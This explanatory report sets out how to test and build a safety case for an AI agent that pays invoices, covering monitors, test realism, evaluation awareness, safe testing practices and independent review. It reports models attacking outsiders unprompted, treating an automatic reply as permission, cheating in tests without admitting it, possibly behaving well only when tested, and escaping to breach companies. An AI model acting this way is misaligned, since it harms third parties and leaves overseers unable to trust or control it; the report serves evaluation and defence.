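The narrow check on payees blocks only payments that finance staff have already said they don't want, and the software doesn't need to understand the invoice. CaMeL would reduce the agent's performance more. Suppose the agent pays 98% of valid invoices on time without it. If CaMeL reduced that by the 13.4 points that Peters-Gill and colleagues measured for the strongest models, the agent would pay about 85% on time and miss the company's 90% requirement. The real loss might be smaller, because invoices are more uniform than the tasks in that study. Still, the company has good reason to start with the payee check and consider CaMeL or FIDES only for outgoing email, where it has no list to check against.

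Somebody also has to write the policies, and published tests provide little evidence of how well companies would do it. Peters-Gill and colleagues used no policies because any choice would have been arbitrary. Bhattarai and Vu consider the difficulty of writing rules for the gate the most serious objection to their approach. They recommend starting with strict rules and adding explicit exceptions that people can audit. The company would immediately need an exception to let payment amounts come from untrusted invoices, and a dishonest supplier could exploit it.

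Even carefully written policies can't enforce some properties. David and colleagues point out that a monitor can't determine why an agent acted, and that their monitor doesn't examine the contents of a message it allows. Good judgement is just as hard to enforce. In one of Costa and colleagues' tests, the user asked the agent to change a password if it found a suspicious transaction. The agent saw a large payment, guessed that it was suspicious without reading its description, and changed the password. The policy correctly allowed this because the agent had used only trusted data.

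A monitor that can only block actions can stop a wrong payment but can't ensure that the agent makes the right one. So the company still has to measure P2's error rate and the share of valid invoices paid on time. It should measure both with the payment software's checks switched on, because a fault in those checks could leave honest suppliers unpaid.

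## Checking that test results carry over to deployment

The evaluator tested a copy of the invoice agent, which paid imaginary bills through a simulated bank. The company will deploy a separate installation connected to its real bank account and suppliers. According to *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024), test results allow statistical predictions about tasks drawn from the same set, but it is less clear how far they apply in another context. Before relying on the results, the company has to find out how the live agent differs from the tested copy.

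### Comparing the tested agent with the live one

| What must match | How a difference could mislead the company | How to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The vendor moves to a cheaper model after the test, and the measured error rate no longer applies | Compare the version recorded in the test with the one in the live agent's logs |
| System prompt (the standing instructions to the model) | The tested copy had a sentence telling it to refer doubtful bills to staff, and the live agent doesn't | Compare the two texts with software |
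| Tools | The simulated bank confirms every payment at once, so the test produces no duplicates | Reproduce the real bank's delays and errors in the test |
| Permissions | The live login can also open accounts, so the agent could do harm that was impossible in the test | Ask the bank for a list of everything the live login can do |
| Filters | The test included an email filter that staff later switch off because it blocks honest replies | Send the live system a harmless message that the filter should block |
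| Memory | Each test began with an empty memory, but the live agent keeps notes from month to month | Repeat some tests with a copy of the live memory |
| Length of task | The tested copy handled one invoice at a time, but the live agent works through 20 a day | Run whole simulated weeks and see whether errors become more common |
| Users | The evaluator wrote clear English, but some suppliers write in fragments or in other languages | Compare the test messages with a random sample of real ones |

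Software can compare two system prompts, but a person has to judge whether test messages resemble real ones. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* suggests taking prompts from recorded conversations with the relevant kind of user. Even then, a model may respond differently to different accounts. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, so that it can refuse a wider range of requests from users OpenAI has flagged as potentially high-risk. An evaluator who sends hundreds of fraudulent invoices might trigger such a flag, and the agent would then be more cautious in the test than in the company's own use. The evaluator can check for this by repeating a few attacks from the company's account.

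Short tests can miss problems that arise in long tasks. A model can hold only a limited amount of text at once, so when an agent reaches that limit, the surrounding software replaces its earlier history with a summary. If the summary leaves out a payment, the agent may pay the same bill again, and a test that starts afresh with each invoice can't reveal this error. AISI has found that raising the cap on an agent's computing power changes its measured capability, so a short test can also underestimate what an agent could do in a full day.

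The evaluator should also attack the finished product, since some flaws appear only when the model and the software around it work together. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how CAISI tested ChatGPT Agent, a product that can use websites on a person's behalf. CAISI found two ordinary security flaws and at first thought that nobody could exploit them. It then combined them with an attack that hijacked the agent, and the combination worked about half the time. Testing only the model or only the software would probably have missed this combined attack.

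Differences between a test and deployment can make a system look more dangerous or safer than it is. In December 2026, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra had taken over Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences, in every completed run. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists several ways the test was easier than a real attack. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, no security team was there to respond, and a Windows feature that protects stored passwords was off. But AISI noted that a larger budget or a human helper could have improved the models' results.

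One of the differences arose by accident, when a mistake in the network's settings let the models reach internal systems without first breaking into the outer ones. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* quotes AISI's researchers as saying that the models therefore began from "a position of assumed compromise". The test is good evidence of what the models can do once inside such a network, but much weaker evidence that they could get in. AISI plans to test the two starting positions separately. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which had helped to review the network's design, warned that the result doesn't prove that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation.

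### What the test of GPT-6 Astra measured

In September, AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra for a different danger, supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker hides malicious code in software that the real target uses. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) measured how often the model would attack outside software developers this way without being asked.

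Souly and colleagues gave the model difficult hacking exercises in which it was allowed to attack certain networks. The notes it received showed that earlier attempts had failed, and internet access appeared to be on by accident. Everything was simulated by other AI models, mainly Anthropic's Opus 5, which made up the result of each command, so no real developer received anything. An AI model also wrote the 100 scenarios, following guidance on which kinds of situation were likely to produce such attacks. Each scenario was run five times, for up to 200 turns, with OpenAI's cyber classifiers, filters designed to block hacking, switched off.

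GPT-6 Astra completed an attack in 29.2% of runs, the older GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). GPT-5.5 faced fewer scenarios. The rates might have been higher with longer runs, because some runs ended while the model was still trying to open a false account.

The 29.2% result shows that, without those filters, GPT-6 Astra will sometimes attack outsiders on its own initiative when it is stuck, and that it did so more often than its predecessors in similar scenarios. The figure doesn't estimate how often the model would do this across all hacking exercises, because the scenarios were chosen to provoke it, and it is even less informative about how the model would behave when paying invoices.

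The system prompt and the user's messages can greatly change such a rate. Souly and colleagues took the ten scenarios that had most often led to attacks in early testing and added one sentence to the user's message: "Anything not listed as in scope is out of scope." Completed attacks fell from 26 in 50 runs to 4 in 49. So a product with clearer instructions than the test used might have a much lower rate than the test found.

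The absence of a real user also affected the results. In the same ten scenarios, GPT-6 Astra asked for permission to take a specific action in 82% of runs. Each time, an automatic reply told it to use its best judgement, where a person might have refused. In 44% of runs, it treated this reply as permission. The invoice agent could make the same mistake if it asked a clerk whether to pay a bill and received an out-of-office message, so the evaluator should test that case.

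The largest unknown is how well the filters work. Souly and colleagues think the filters would probably have blocked much of this behaviour, but didn't measure how much. About 2.9% of runs would still end in an attack if the filters stopped 90% of attacks, and about 0.3% would if they stopped 99%. The test gives no basis for choosing between these figures. A filter designed to detect hacking might also miss an agent that pays a bill without authority.

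OpenAI's own test ranked the two models in the opposite order from AISI's, in which GPT-6 Astra looked more than four times as dangerous as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI simulated internal tasks for Codex, its coding agent, and reported that GPT-6 Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, by the software security company Socket, gives the counts as 34 for GPT-6 Astra and 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol in 54,218 tasks, or about 1 task in 1,600 and 1 in 740.

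Both results can be correct, because the tasks were different. Ordinary office work is more like OpenAI's tasks, but AISI's scenarios are a better guide to what an agent might do when it can't finish its work by permitted means. The company needs to test both situations. To test the second, it could give the invoice agent a valid bill that the agent has no authorised way to pay.

### Whether the model recognises the test

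A model has evaluation awareness when it detects that it is being tested. If this changes its behaviour, the test results may not show how it will behave in real use.

Suppose researchers find signs of evaluation awareness in 2% of a model's tests at the start of training and in 20% at the end. This rise would make the model's other test results harder to interpret. If the model misbehaves less in tests by the end, it may have become better behaved, or it may just recognise more of the tests.

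A rate like this depends on how researchers detect awareness. They usually search the model's written reasoning for statements that it is in a test, which misses any recognition the model doesn't write down. Souly and colleagues found that their software also sometimes missed written statements when it analysed a whole GPT-6 Astra transcript, because the model's reasoning differed so much from that of earlier models, so they switched to analysing each message separately. A higher rate for a newer model could therefore come partly from a better detector.

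OpenAI acknowledges that evaluation awareness limits what its tests of GPT-6 Astra show. The news site Transformer calls the model "remarkably aware of being evaluated" and reports a concern that it might be behaving well to pass the tests.

In AISI's test, awareness may have made the model look worse. GPT-6 Astra sometimes said it was attacking because its surroundings were simulated, but its reasoning was inconsistent. Within a single run it often called the same target real at one point and simulated at another, and it sometimes attacked after calling the target probably real. It once decided that a 64-character string was fake because it counted only 63 characters. Souly and colleagues think the model may have been justifying its attacks rather than explaining what caused them. They can't say how much of the difference between GPT-6 Astra and the older models came from awareness.

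Researchers try to reduce the problem by making tests more realistic. Souly and colleagues gave the simulating model tools to help with details it had been getting wrong. They also prompted it to notice when GPT-6 Astra had spotted a mistake, correct the mistake, and continue. GPT-6 Astra still found some real inaccuracies. Test environments can also contain unintended clues. When AISI put an agent called OpenClaw in an isolated part of its research platform, the agent identified AISI by name and worked out who one of its human operators was, despite initial precautions.

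Testers can check how realistic their tests are by comparing them with records of real use. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI laboratory, and found no confirmed cases. According to a summary by the website Nexairi Mentis, the models couldn't reliably tell these tests from real deployment. This makes the result more convincing, but the models might still sabotage research in situations the tests didn't include.

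The company has no records of real use yet, but it can create some. For ten weeks, the agent could read each day's real invoices and decide what to do with them while staff continued to pay the bills. The evaluator would then compare these decisions with those the agent made in the test. Suppose it refers 12% of invoices to staff in the test but 5% in this trial. With 100 invoices in each group, the difference could easily be chance. With 1,000 in each, which is what ten weeks would provide, the difference is almost certainly not chance, and she should find out why the agent refers more invoices in the test.

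A trial like this is good for measuring common behaviour, such as P2's rate of wrong payments, but it may contain no fraud. Best practices and validated methods for monitoring deployed AI systems are also still at an early stage, according to a NIST report (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026). P1, which forbids payments to unapproved accounts, depends much less on trials and monitoring, because the payment software blocks those payments whether or not the model recognises a test.

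### Leaked tests

A model may do well in a test because it has seen the answers. Suppose the vendor used most of last year's invoices to set up the agent, and the evaluator then draws her P2 test from the same archive. The agent gets 0.05% of familiar invoices wrong and 0.3% of new ones. If 80% of the test invoices are familiar, the error rate she should expect to measure is

$$0.8 \times 0.05\% + 0.2 \times 0.3\% = 0.1\%.$$

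This is half of P2's limit of 0.2%, but the agent exceeds the limit on new invoices. She can avoid the error by using only invoices that arrived after the vendor last had access to the archive. If she has to use older ones, she should report the results for familiar and new invoices separately.

Published tests have the same weakness, because anyone can train a model on them. In July 2026, NIST began a testing programme that uses data kept out of public view, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. An evaluator without such data can write new versions of published tasks. If the agent does much worse on new versions that are no harder, it has probably seen the originals.

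An agent with internet access can also find answers during the test. AISI notes that other researchers have caught models searching online for existing solutions. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that in AISI's own hacking tests, every model it checked tried to cheat at least some of the time, where cheating means taking a forbidden or out-of-scope action to reach the goal. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat in 12.6% of tests. The models didn't reliably admit it when asked and often didn't mention it in their reasoning. An evaluator therefore needs a record of the agent's actions, including every page it opened.

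### Mistakes by automated judges

For most payments, the evaluator can compare the agent's decision with the simulated bank's record. P3, which forbids disclosing account data to outsiders, is harder to score because somebody has to read the agent's emails. A language model can do this quickly, but its mistakes matter most when breaches are rare. If a share $p$ of emails contain a breach, and the judge catches a share $s$ of those and wrongly flags a share $f$ of the others, it will flag

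$$q = sp + f(1-p)$$

of all emails. Suppose 6 of 3,000 emails disclose account data, and the judge catches 90% of breaches and wrongly flags 1% of harmless emails. It will flag about 35 emails, which suggests a breach rate of 1.2% when the true rate is 0.2%.

A person can read the 35 flagged emails and discard the 30 or so false alarms. But this doesn't find breaches that the judge missed, and P3 allows no breaches. To estimate the judge's miss rate, the evaluator can add 50 emails to the set, each containing a disclosure she has written. If the judge catches 45, it missed 10%, but with a sample this small the true rate could be as high as about 20%. It could be even higher for disclosures unlike the ones she thought of, such as a secret that the agent reveals one digit at a time.

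AISI also calibrates its automatic graders with scores from human experts, and warns against making strong claims from automated tests alone. In the GPT-6 Astra test, Souly and colleagues repeatedly revised the graders' instructions and had people review the results.

### Testing dangerous actions without harming outsiders

Making a test more realistic can also make it more dangerous. According to OpenAI, AISI left internet access on for the July 2026 tests so that agents could download tools and work more like human attackers. The agents targeted real outsiders, even though the instructions named the networks they were allowed to attack. Willison was not surprised, because AISI had allowed unrestricted internet access and turned off the classifiers.

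AISI has since used simulations to study the same behaviour. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) describes 100 scenarios that AISI built to find out how common such attacks are. The Zero Energy tests ran without internet access.

On 16 October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test highly capable AI agents. The practices address what the agencies call control incidents, in which an agent takes significant action that nobody instructed and breaches its operator's limits. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* lists unauthorised financial transactions among the agencies' examples. The agencies advise operators to expect that agents will often find and exploit mistakes in the controls.

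Several of the practices apply before a test begins. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that operators should give agents only the access their tasks require, use disposable computers where possible, and restrict network access to approved destinations through a monitored gateway. They should attack these controls themselves before relying on them, and plant canaries, which are decoys that reveal when an agent has gone somewhere it shouldn't. A run should start only if senior leaders are satisfied with the risk.

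For the invoice agent, the evaluator could follow these practices in five steps:

1. She runs the agent on a temporary computer that can reach only the model provider, the simulated bank and mailboxes she owns.
2. From that computer, she tries to contact the real bank and a real supplier. Both attempts must fail before the test can begin.
3. She hides a fake bank password in an old email and sets an alarm to go off if the agent uses it.
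4. She checks that she can stop the agent, and that it stops automatically if the monitoring fails.
5. The owner of the company reviews the remaining risks and decides whether to proceed.

The second step matters because an operator can easily assume that a connection is closed, as Anthropic did before its models broke into three organisations.

Critics object that the practices do little for the people an escaped agent harms. In the TechRadar opinion article, the Mitiga executive points out that the document is mainly for organisations that train or test agents, but none of the outside organisations affected in the recent incidents was doing either at the time. He also criticises its definition of a control incident, which excludes actions caused by prompt injection because it treats them as instructed. Under that definition, if the fraudster used prompt injection to make the invoice agent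 send him money, the company would not have had a control incident.

The criticism is stronger for what happens after an escape than before one. An agent that can't reach the internet can't attack outsiders through it, so the restrictions on access protect them as well. But once an agent has got out, outsiders may depend on its operator to tell them that they have been affected. The executive acknowledges that one of the practices is for laboratories to notify those affected, but reports that Google took about four months to confirm that its Gemini model had breached three companies in May. Another practice is for a laboratory to revoke the credentials under its own control, which leaves the affected organisation to find and cancel any that the agent obtained there.

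The evaluator can prepare for this by listing everyone the test could affect if its barriers failed, including the bank, the suppliers and the model provider, with a contact and a notification deadline for each. The executive also advises organisations to rely on logs from the system an agent acts on, and to treat the agent's own account as an unverified claim. After the test, the evaluator can therefore ask the real bank and a few suppliers to confirm that they received nothing from the test.

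## Writing the safety case and having it reviewed

The company now has test results, reviewed payment software, a comparison of the tested agent with the live one, and several lists of assumptions. Its owner has to decide whether to switch the agent on, but she can't easily tell from this material whether P1, which forbids payments to unapproved accounts, will hold. A safety case is the written argument that connects these documents. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) quotes the UK Ministry of Defence's definition, under which the argument must be "compelling, comprehensible, and valid" and must concern "a given application in a given environment". A safety case for paying invoices therefore wouldn't cover an agent that also negotiated prices.

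Safety cases come from safety-critical industries, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) presents them as one way for developers of the most capable models to explain why they think a system is safe enough to build or release.

A safety case connects claims to evidence through an argument. A claim is a statement that could be false, such as P1. Evidence is what somebody observed, such as 40 test payments that the software refused. The argument is the reason the evidence supports the claim. The 40 refusals support P1 only if the agent has no other way to pay anyone. An assumption is something the argument depends on but the evidence doesn't establish.

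### A short safety case for P1

The top claim is that the live agent will never pay an account that finance staff have not approved. It rests on four smaller claims.

| Claim | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| C1: The agent can pay only through the payment software | The bank's list of logins that can make payments; the evaluator's failed attempts to pay by other routes | The agent cannot use a clerk's bank password |
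| C2: The software refuses any account that is not on the approved list when the payment goes out | A code review; refused test payments, including one to an account that staff had removed a second earlier | The code under review is the code that runs |
| C3: The agent cannot change the list or the software | A record of the agent's permissions; failed attempts to edit both | Nobody at the software vendor has altered either |
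| C4: C1 to C3 will stay true | A rule that staff repeat the tests after any change to the software or its connections | Staff follow the rule |

To pay an unapproved account, the agent would have to bypass the software, get a forbidden payment through it, or tamper with the software or its list. C1 to C3 rule out these routes, and C4 extends the result to next month.

A reviewer could challenge the assumption behind C1, because the agent might still find a clerk's bank password in an old email. Searching the mailbox for the word "password" wouldn't rule this out, since the password could be in a screenshot. The company could get better evidence by changing the system. It could ask the bank to require a physical security device for every staff login, and the evaluator would then enter a clerk's real password from the agent's computer without the device. If the bank refuses the login, the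 company no longer has to assume that the mailbox contains no passwords. It still has to assume that no clerk will approve a login he didn't start, but it can train clerks and test them on that.

### AISI's five steps

P3, which forbids disclosing account data to outsiders, needs a longer case, because no simple check can recognise every disclosure. The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* sets out five steps for gathering the evidence. The institute wrote them for developers who want to stop people misusing a model, but the company can apply them to P3.

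1. **State the requirement.** A developer turns a usage policy ("users may not do this") into a requirement ("the safeguards must prevent users from doing this"), preferably with the attackers and assumptions it has in mind. The company might require that the declared fraudster, sending 200 emails from one supplier's mailbox, learn nothing about the account that honest handling of the invoices wouldn't reveal. It assumes that the mail server admits only approved suppliers.
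2. **List the safeguards.** System safeguards stop people who can reach the system from getting harmful behaviour out of it. Access safeguards keep attackers away from it. Maintenance safeguards keep the others effective over time. For P3, the company has a check on outgoing email, the mail-server rule, and a monthly search for newly published attacks.
3. **Document the evidence.** This can include attacks by people, attacks by software, and tests on existing datasets. AISI wants third parties either to gather the evidence or to assess what the developer gathered.
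4. **Plan regular reassessment.** New attacks appear after deployment, so the company might repeat the tests every three months and whenever the vendor changes the model.
5. **Judge whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient.** The developer combines them into a justification that the requirement is met and will stay met. AISI sees value in sending it to outsiders for criticism and in publishing a version, with redactions if necessary.

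The fifth step requires a standard for "sufficient", but none of the steps provides one. AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* addresses what developers should measure and what threshold they should set for a given level of risk.

### From red-team results to a risk threshold

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, by Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), some of whom work at AISI, covers a model that is capable enough to help with some harm. Its developer has to argue that its safeguards hold, whereas the developer of a model too weak to help can simply argue that it lacks the ability. The safety case's top claim is that the assistant adds no more expected harm than a threshold $T$, measured for example in deaths or dollars a year.

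The safety case assumes an attacker with little relevant experience and less than $30,000. The developer's experts write a set of harmful requests that such a person would need to make. A red team then tries to get each one answered, and graders score every answer from 0 (useless) to 1 (as helpful as the model would be without safeguards). This produces a curve for each red teamer that relates time spent evading the safeguards to the number of requests fulfilled.

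The developer tests account bans separately, because constant bans would slow the red team and make its results erratic. Red teamers keep their accounts but learn when they would have been banned, and the developer adds time to their scores. A second team works out how much time to add by trying to get around the identity checks for new accounts.

The next step turns time into risk. Let $a$ be the number of attempts a year, $D$ the damage from each success, $f(t)$ the distribution of how long novices will keep trying, and $p(t)$ the chance of success after time $t$. The expected harm per year is

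$$R = aD\int_0^\infty p(t)\,f(t)\,dt.$$

Experts estimate $a$, $D$, $f$, and what $p$ would be with no assistant. Tests of the model's dangerous capabilities help them estimate $p$ for an assistant without safeguards. The red team's results then show how far safeguards delay the attacker. If he makes $Q$ requests a day without safeguards, and evading them for $r$ requests takes an extra time $E(r)$, then

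$$p_{\text{with}}\!\left(\frac{r}{Q}+E(r)\right)=p_{\text{without}}\!\left(\frac{r}{Q}\right).$$

In other words, he has the same chance of success as before, but reaches it later.

Suppose there are 100 attempts a year and each success does $50 million of damage. Of the novices, 70% give up after 30 days and the other 30% after 120 days. Evading the safeguards takes as long as the work itself, so a novice who spends 30 days makes 15 days' progress.

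| Situation | Chance of success after 30 days | Chance of success after 120 days | Average chance | Expected harm a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.22% | $11 million |
| Assistant without safeguards | 1% | 5% | 2.2% | $110 million |
| Assistant with safeguards | 0.2% | 2% | 0.74% | $37 million |

With safeguards, the assistant adds $26 million a year to the harm that would happen anyway. If $T$ is $30 million, the developer may release it. But if the experts had estimated 120 attempts instead of 100, the added harm would be $31.2 million, and the developer could not release the assistant despite the same red-team results. Clymer and colleagues call their model a "toy model" with highly uncertain parameters, and advise caution when a safety case is sensitive to the model's details. They still think an uncertain model is generally more helpful than none.

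The safety case also has to stay true after release, when many more people will be looking for weaknesses. The developer therefore promises to keep the red team working and to correct the deployment within a month of any forecast that the risk will exceed $T$. To check whether a month is fast enough, Clymer and colleagues simulated the sudden appearance of a universal jailbreak, which makes the safeguards useless for every request. With their example numbers, the risk took three months to cross the threshold, because novices still needed time to finish their attempts. They leave open how to handle harms that take only a few days. The invoice agent could cause such a harm, since a thief could take $10,000 on the day he found a way in.

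Several claims in the case are supported only by expert judgement, including the claims that the harmful requests are representative and that the model could cause serious harm in only one way. The arithmetic connects the red team's results to a decision, but a reviewer should spend most of their time on the experts' assumptions.

### Assumptions that developers can and cannot justify

In *Declare and Justify* (2024), Barnett and Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute examine the common argument that a model is safe because evaluators couldn't get it to do anything dangerous. They identify three assumptions about existing models that it depends on, and judge each one separately for misuse by people and for harm that a model causes on its own.

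| Assumption | Misuse by people | A model acting on its own |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators have considered every relevant route to harm | May be justifiable, though hard against states | Much harder, because the model may notice routes that people miss |
| A model that fails the test task would also fail the dangerous one | May be justifiable, if evaluators understand the routes as well as attackers do | No clear way to justify it, because the model may not need the skill under test |
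| Evaluators have drawn out the model's full ability | May be justifiable, if evaluators have more access than attackers | No clear way to justify it, because the model may underperform on purpose |

Barnett and Thiergart are more pessimistic about forecasts for future models. Developers look for weaker abilities that should appear before the dangerous ones, as an early warning. This works only if the weaker abilities always come first, and early enough for someone to react, and Barnett and Thiergart find that nobody can rigorously justify either assumption. They think developers could track what makes models more capable, such as computing power and data, but when they wrote, no forecaster had a track record of using such information to predict accurately.

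Barnett and Thiergart want regulators to make developers publish their assumptions, justify them, and submit the justifications to outside experts. They want development to stop if the justifications are inadequate, even when no test has found anything dangerous. The paper reports no experiments, and its judgements about what "may be justifiable" are the opinions of two researchers.

Events since 2024 mostly support their doubts about models acting on their own. OpenAI's agents used a software package service as a message board, which OpenAI had not foreseen. GPT-6 Astra's awareness of being tested also makes it harder to defend the assumption that tests show a model's full ability. In 2025, Clymer and colleagues offered as evidence that an AI assistant could not cause large-scale harm autonomously, and that language models did not seem able to fake good behaviour reliably enough to survive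 safety testing. The incidents of 2026 don't refute either claim, but a developer could no longer cite them without new evidence.

Outsiders have gained more access since 2024, and some are now testing such assumptions directly. One group is examining whether monitors could detect the reasoning behind an attempt by OpenAI's models to undermine their developer. But it is still very difficult to make results informative outside the specific settings tested, says Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026).

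The company's case for P1 does not need the second and third assumptions, because it relies on the payment software instead of the model. The company still has to assume that it has thought of every route to the bank, which is why the clerk's password deserves so much attention.

### The Nimrod safety case

A more basic criticism is that people who write a safety case usually want the system approved, so they look for evidence that it is safe. The best-known example is the safety case for the Nimrod, a British reconnaissance aircraft. On 2 September 2006, leaking fuel met a hot pipe and set a Nimrod on fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board.

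*The Nimrod Review*, Haddon-Cave's 2009 inquiry for the British government, reports that BAE Systems, the manufacturer, drew up the Nimrod's safety case with a Ministry of Defence team. The work took nearly four years and cost over £400,000. Haddon-Cave found that those involved widely assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years (quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*). He concluded that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss of the aircraft (reproduced in Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*).

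Haddon-Cave (2017) said in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, a speech to engineers, that forty per cent of the risks, including the fatal one, were still open or poorly controlled when officials signed off the Nimrod safety case during a PowerPoint presentation. The crews and engineers who worked with the aircraft had no part in writing it, and few knew it existed. He calls military safety cases of this kind "self-fulfilling prophesies", whose writers argued that the equipment was safe instead of asking what could make it unsafe. Auditors tended to check whether the writers had followed the process, not whether the argument was right.

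The Nimrod is a single example, so it can't show how often safety cases fail or whether the aircraft would have been safer without one. But Haddon-Cave points out that an earlier inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash had heard many of the same complaints. He calls safety cases invaluable when people use them properly, and he didn't want to abolish them. He recommended renaming them "Risk Cases", keeping them short, and giving a major role to the people who operate and maintain the equipment.

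Finance staff should therefore help write the case for the invoice agent, because a consultant might never learn that clerks share passwords by email. The company should also be wary of its own version of "safe anyway", such as the argument that a ten-week trial passed without a theft.

### What an independent reviewer needs

Defenders of safety cases reply that authors will always favour their own system, so someone else should be paid for finding the flaws. In Clymer and colleagues' example, red teamers receive large payments for getting past the safeguards and own no shares in the developer. The company could likewise pay a reviewer a fixed fee, plus a bonus for each flaw the evaluator confirms.

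Reviewers need access, time, and freedom to publish as well as independence. The Nimrod safety case had an independent adviser, the defence technology company QinetiQ, but the fatal risk was still missed. The agreements that AI developers signed with outside reviewers in late 2026 differ in how much access, time, and freedom to publish they give.

| Reviewer and developer | What the reviewer may examine | What the reviewer may publish |
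|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Internal systems, roughly as Anthropic's own risk assessors can; not customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | Findings without Anthropic's approval; Anthropic may require narrow redactions, which METR may criticise publicly |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chapter on chemical and biological weapons in one risk report | Only what Anthropic approves |
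| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records | Two reports; OpenAI may redact confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI's alignment tests, their results and safety case documents | Nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

Reuters describes Anthropic's agreements in *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* (October 2026). Six people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, have Anthropic hardware and office space. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), describes OpenAI's agreements of 16 November with four reviewers. Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months, and Transluce's first assessment lasts six weeks. METR's agreement with OpenAI covers misbehaviour in one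 large training run. Goodfire studies the internal workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

Access determines which claims a reviewer can check. For P1, a reviewer who sees only the company's report can check the reasoning but not whether the software refuses payments. To check that, he needs the code, a copy of the system to attack, and private conversations with the clerks. METR has asked developers for private interviews with staff. The terms of access matter too, because they can limit what a reviewer publishes. Under its agreement with OpenAI, Apollo may not publish what it learns from OpenAI's employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can tell readers that it declined.

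Staff must also be willing to talk. In October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, including one who had co-led its safety case programme and another who had been METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation. Korbak, Wang and Balesni warn in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that their dismissal has made former colleagues afraid to work openly with outside experts. OpenAI replied that the three had broken clear policies on sensitive information and that the decision had nothing to do with raising safety concerns, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. Outsiders can't easily tell which account is right, but either way, employees need to know in advance what they may tell a reviewer.

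Some secrecy is reasonable, because a reviewer who published the exact wording that defeats the invoice agent would help the fraudster. But Reuters reports that the information developers most want to protect as trade secrets can also matter in judging a model's risks. It helps if reviewers can publish what they couldn't check and how each redaction affects their conclusions, as Apollo is allowed to do.

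Money can compromise a reviewer too. Anthropic pays Accenture, a consulting firm, to evaluate it, and the two already ran a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argues in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess. Anthropic is also discussing pilots with nonprofits that would use their own funding, which would remove the payment, but Anthropic would still choose the reviewer. The invoice company can avoid both problems by choosing its own reviewer instead of accepting one the vendor hired.

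### Which commitments are binding

In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI said in September 2026 that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier training run with reinforcement learning continues. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that they would be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. Under the guidelines, someone outside the training team looks for flaws in the safety case and writes a dissent report, and the team must respond. Senior leaders then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run, as 卜 reports in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn. Auditors must have enough access to verify the case, and a discovery that could invalidate it triggers a plan to pause the affected runs.

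The dissent report directly addresses the Nimrod problem, though its author still works for OpenAI. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out that the guidelines also left out deployment. By November, in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI described safety cases as part of its process and said that a model had to pass a safety review before moving from research to internal use, or from internal use to public release. OpenAI made these rules itself and can change them.

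The promises to admit outside reviewers are also voluntary. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged in September to match Anthropic's promise to embed evaluators with employee-level access. Mowshowitz welcomes OpenAI's November agreements but argues that they fall well short of the pledge, because they are brief pilots that restrict whom the reviewers can talk to. None of the agreements has reviewers check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. In December, Apollo's head of research complained that OpenAI had reduced the assessment to "one part of one model's training" (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*). OpenAI calls this a mischaracterisation.

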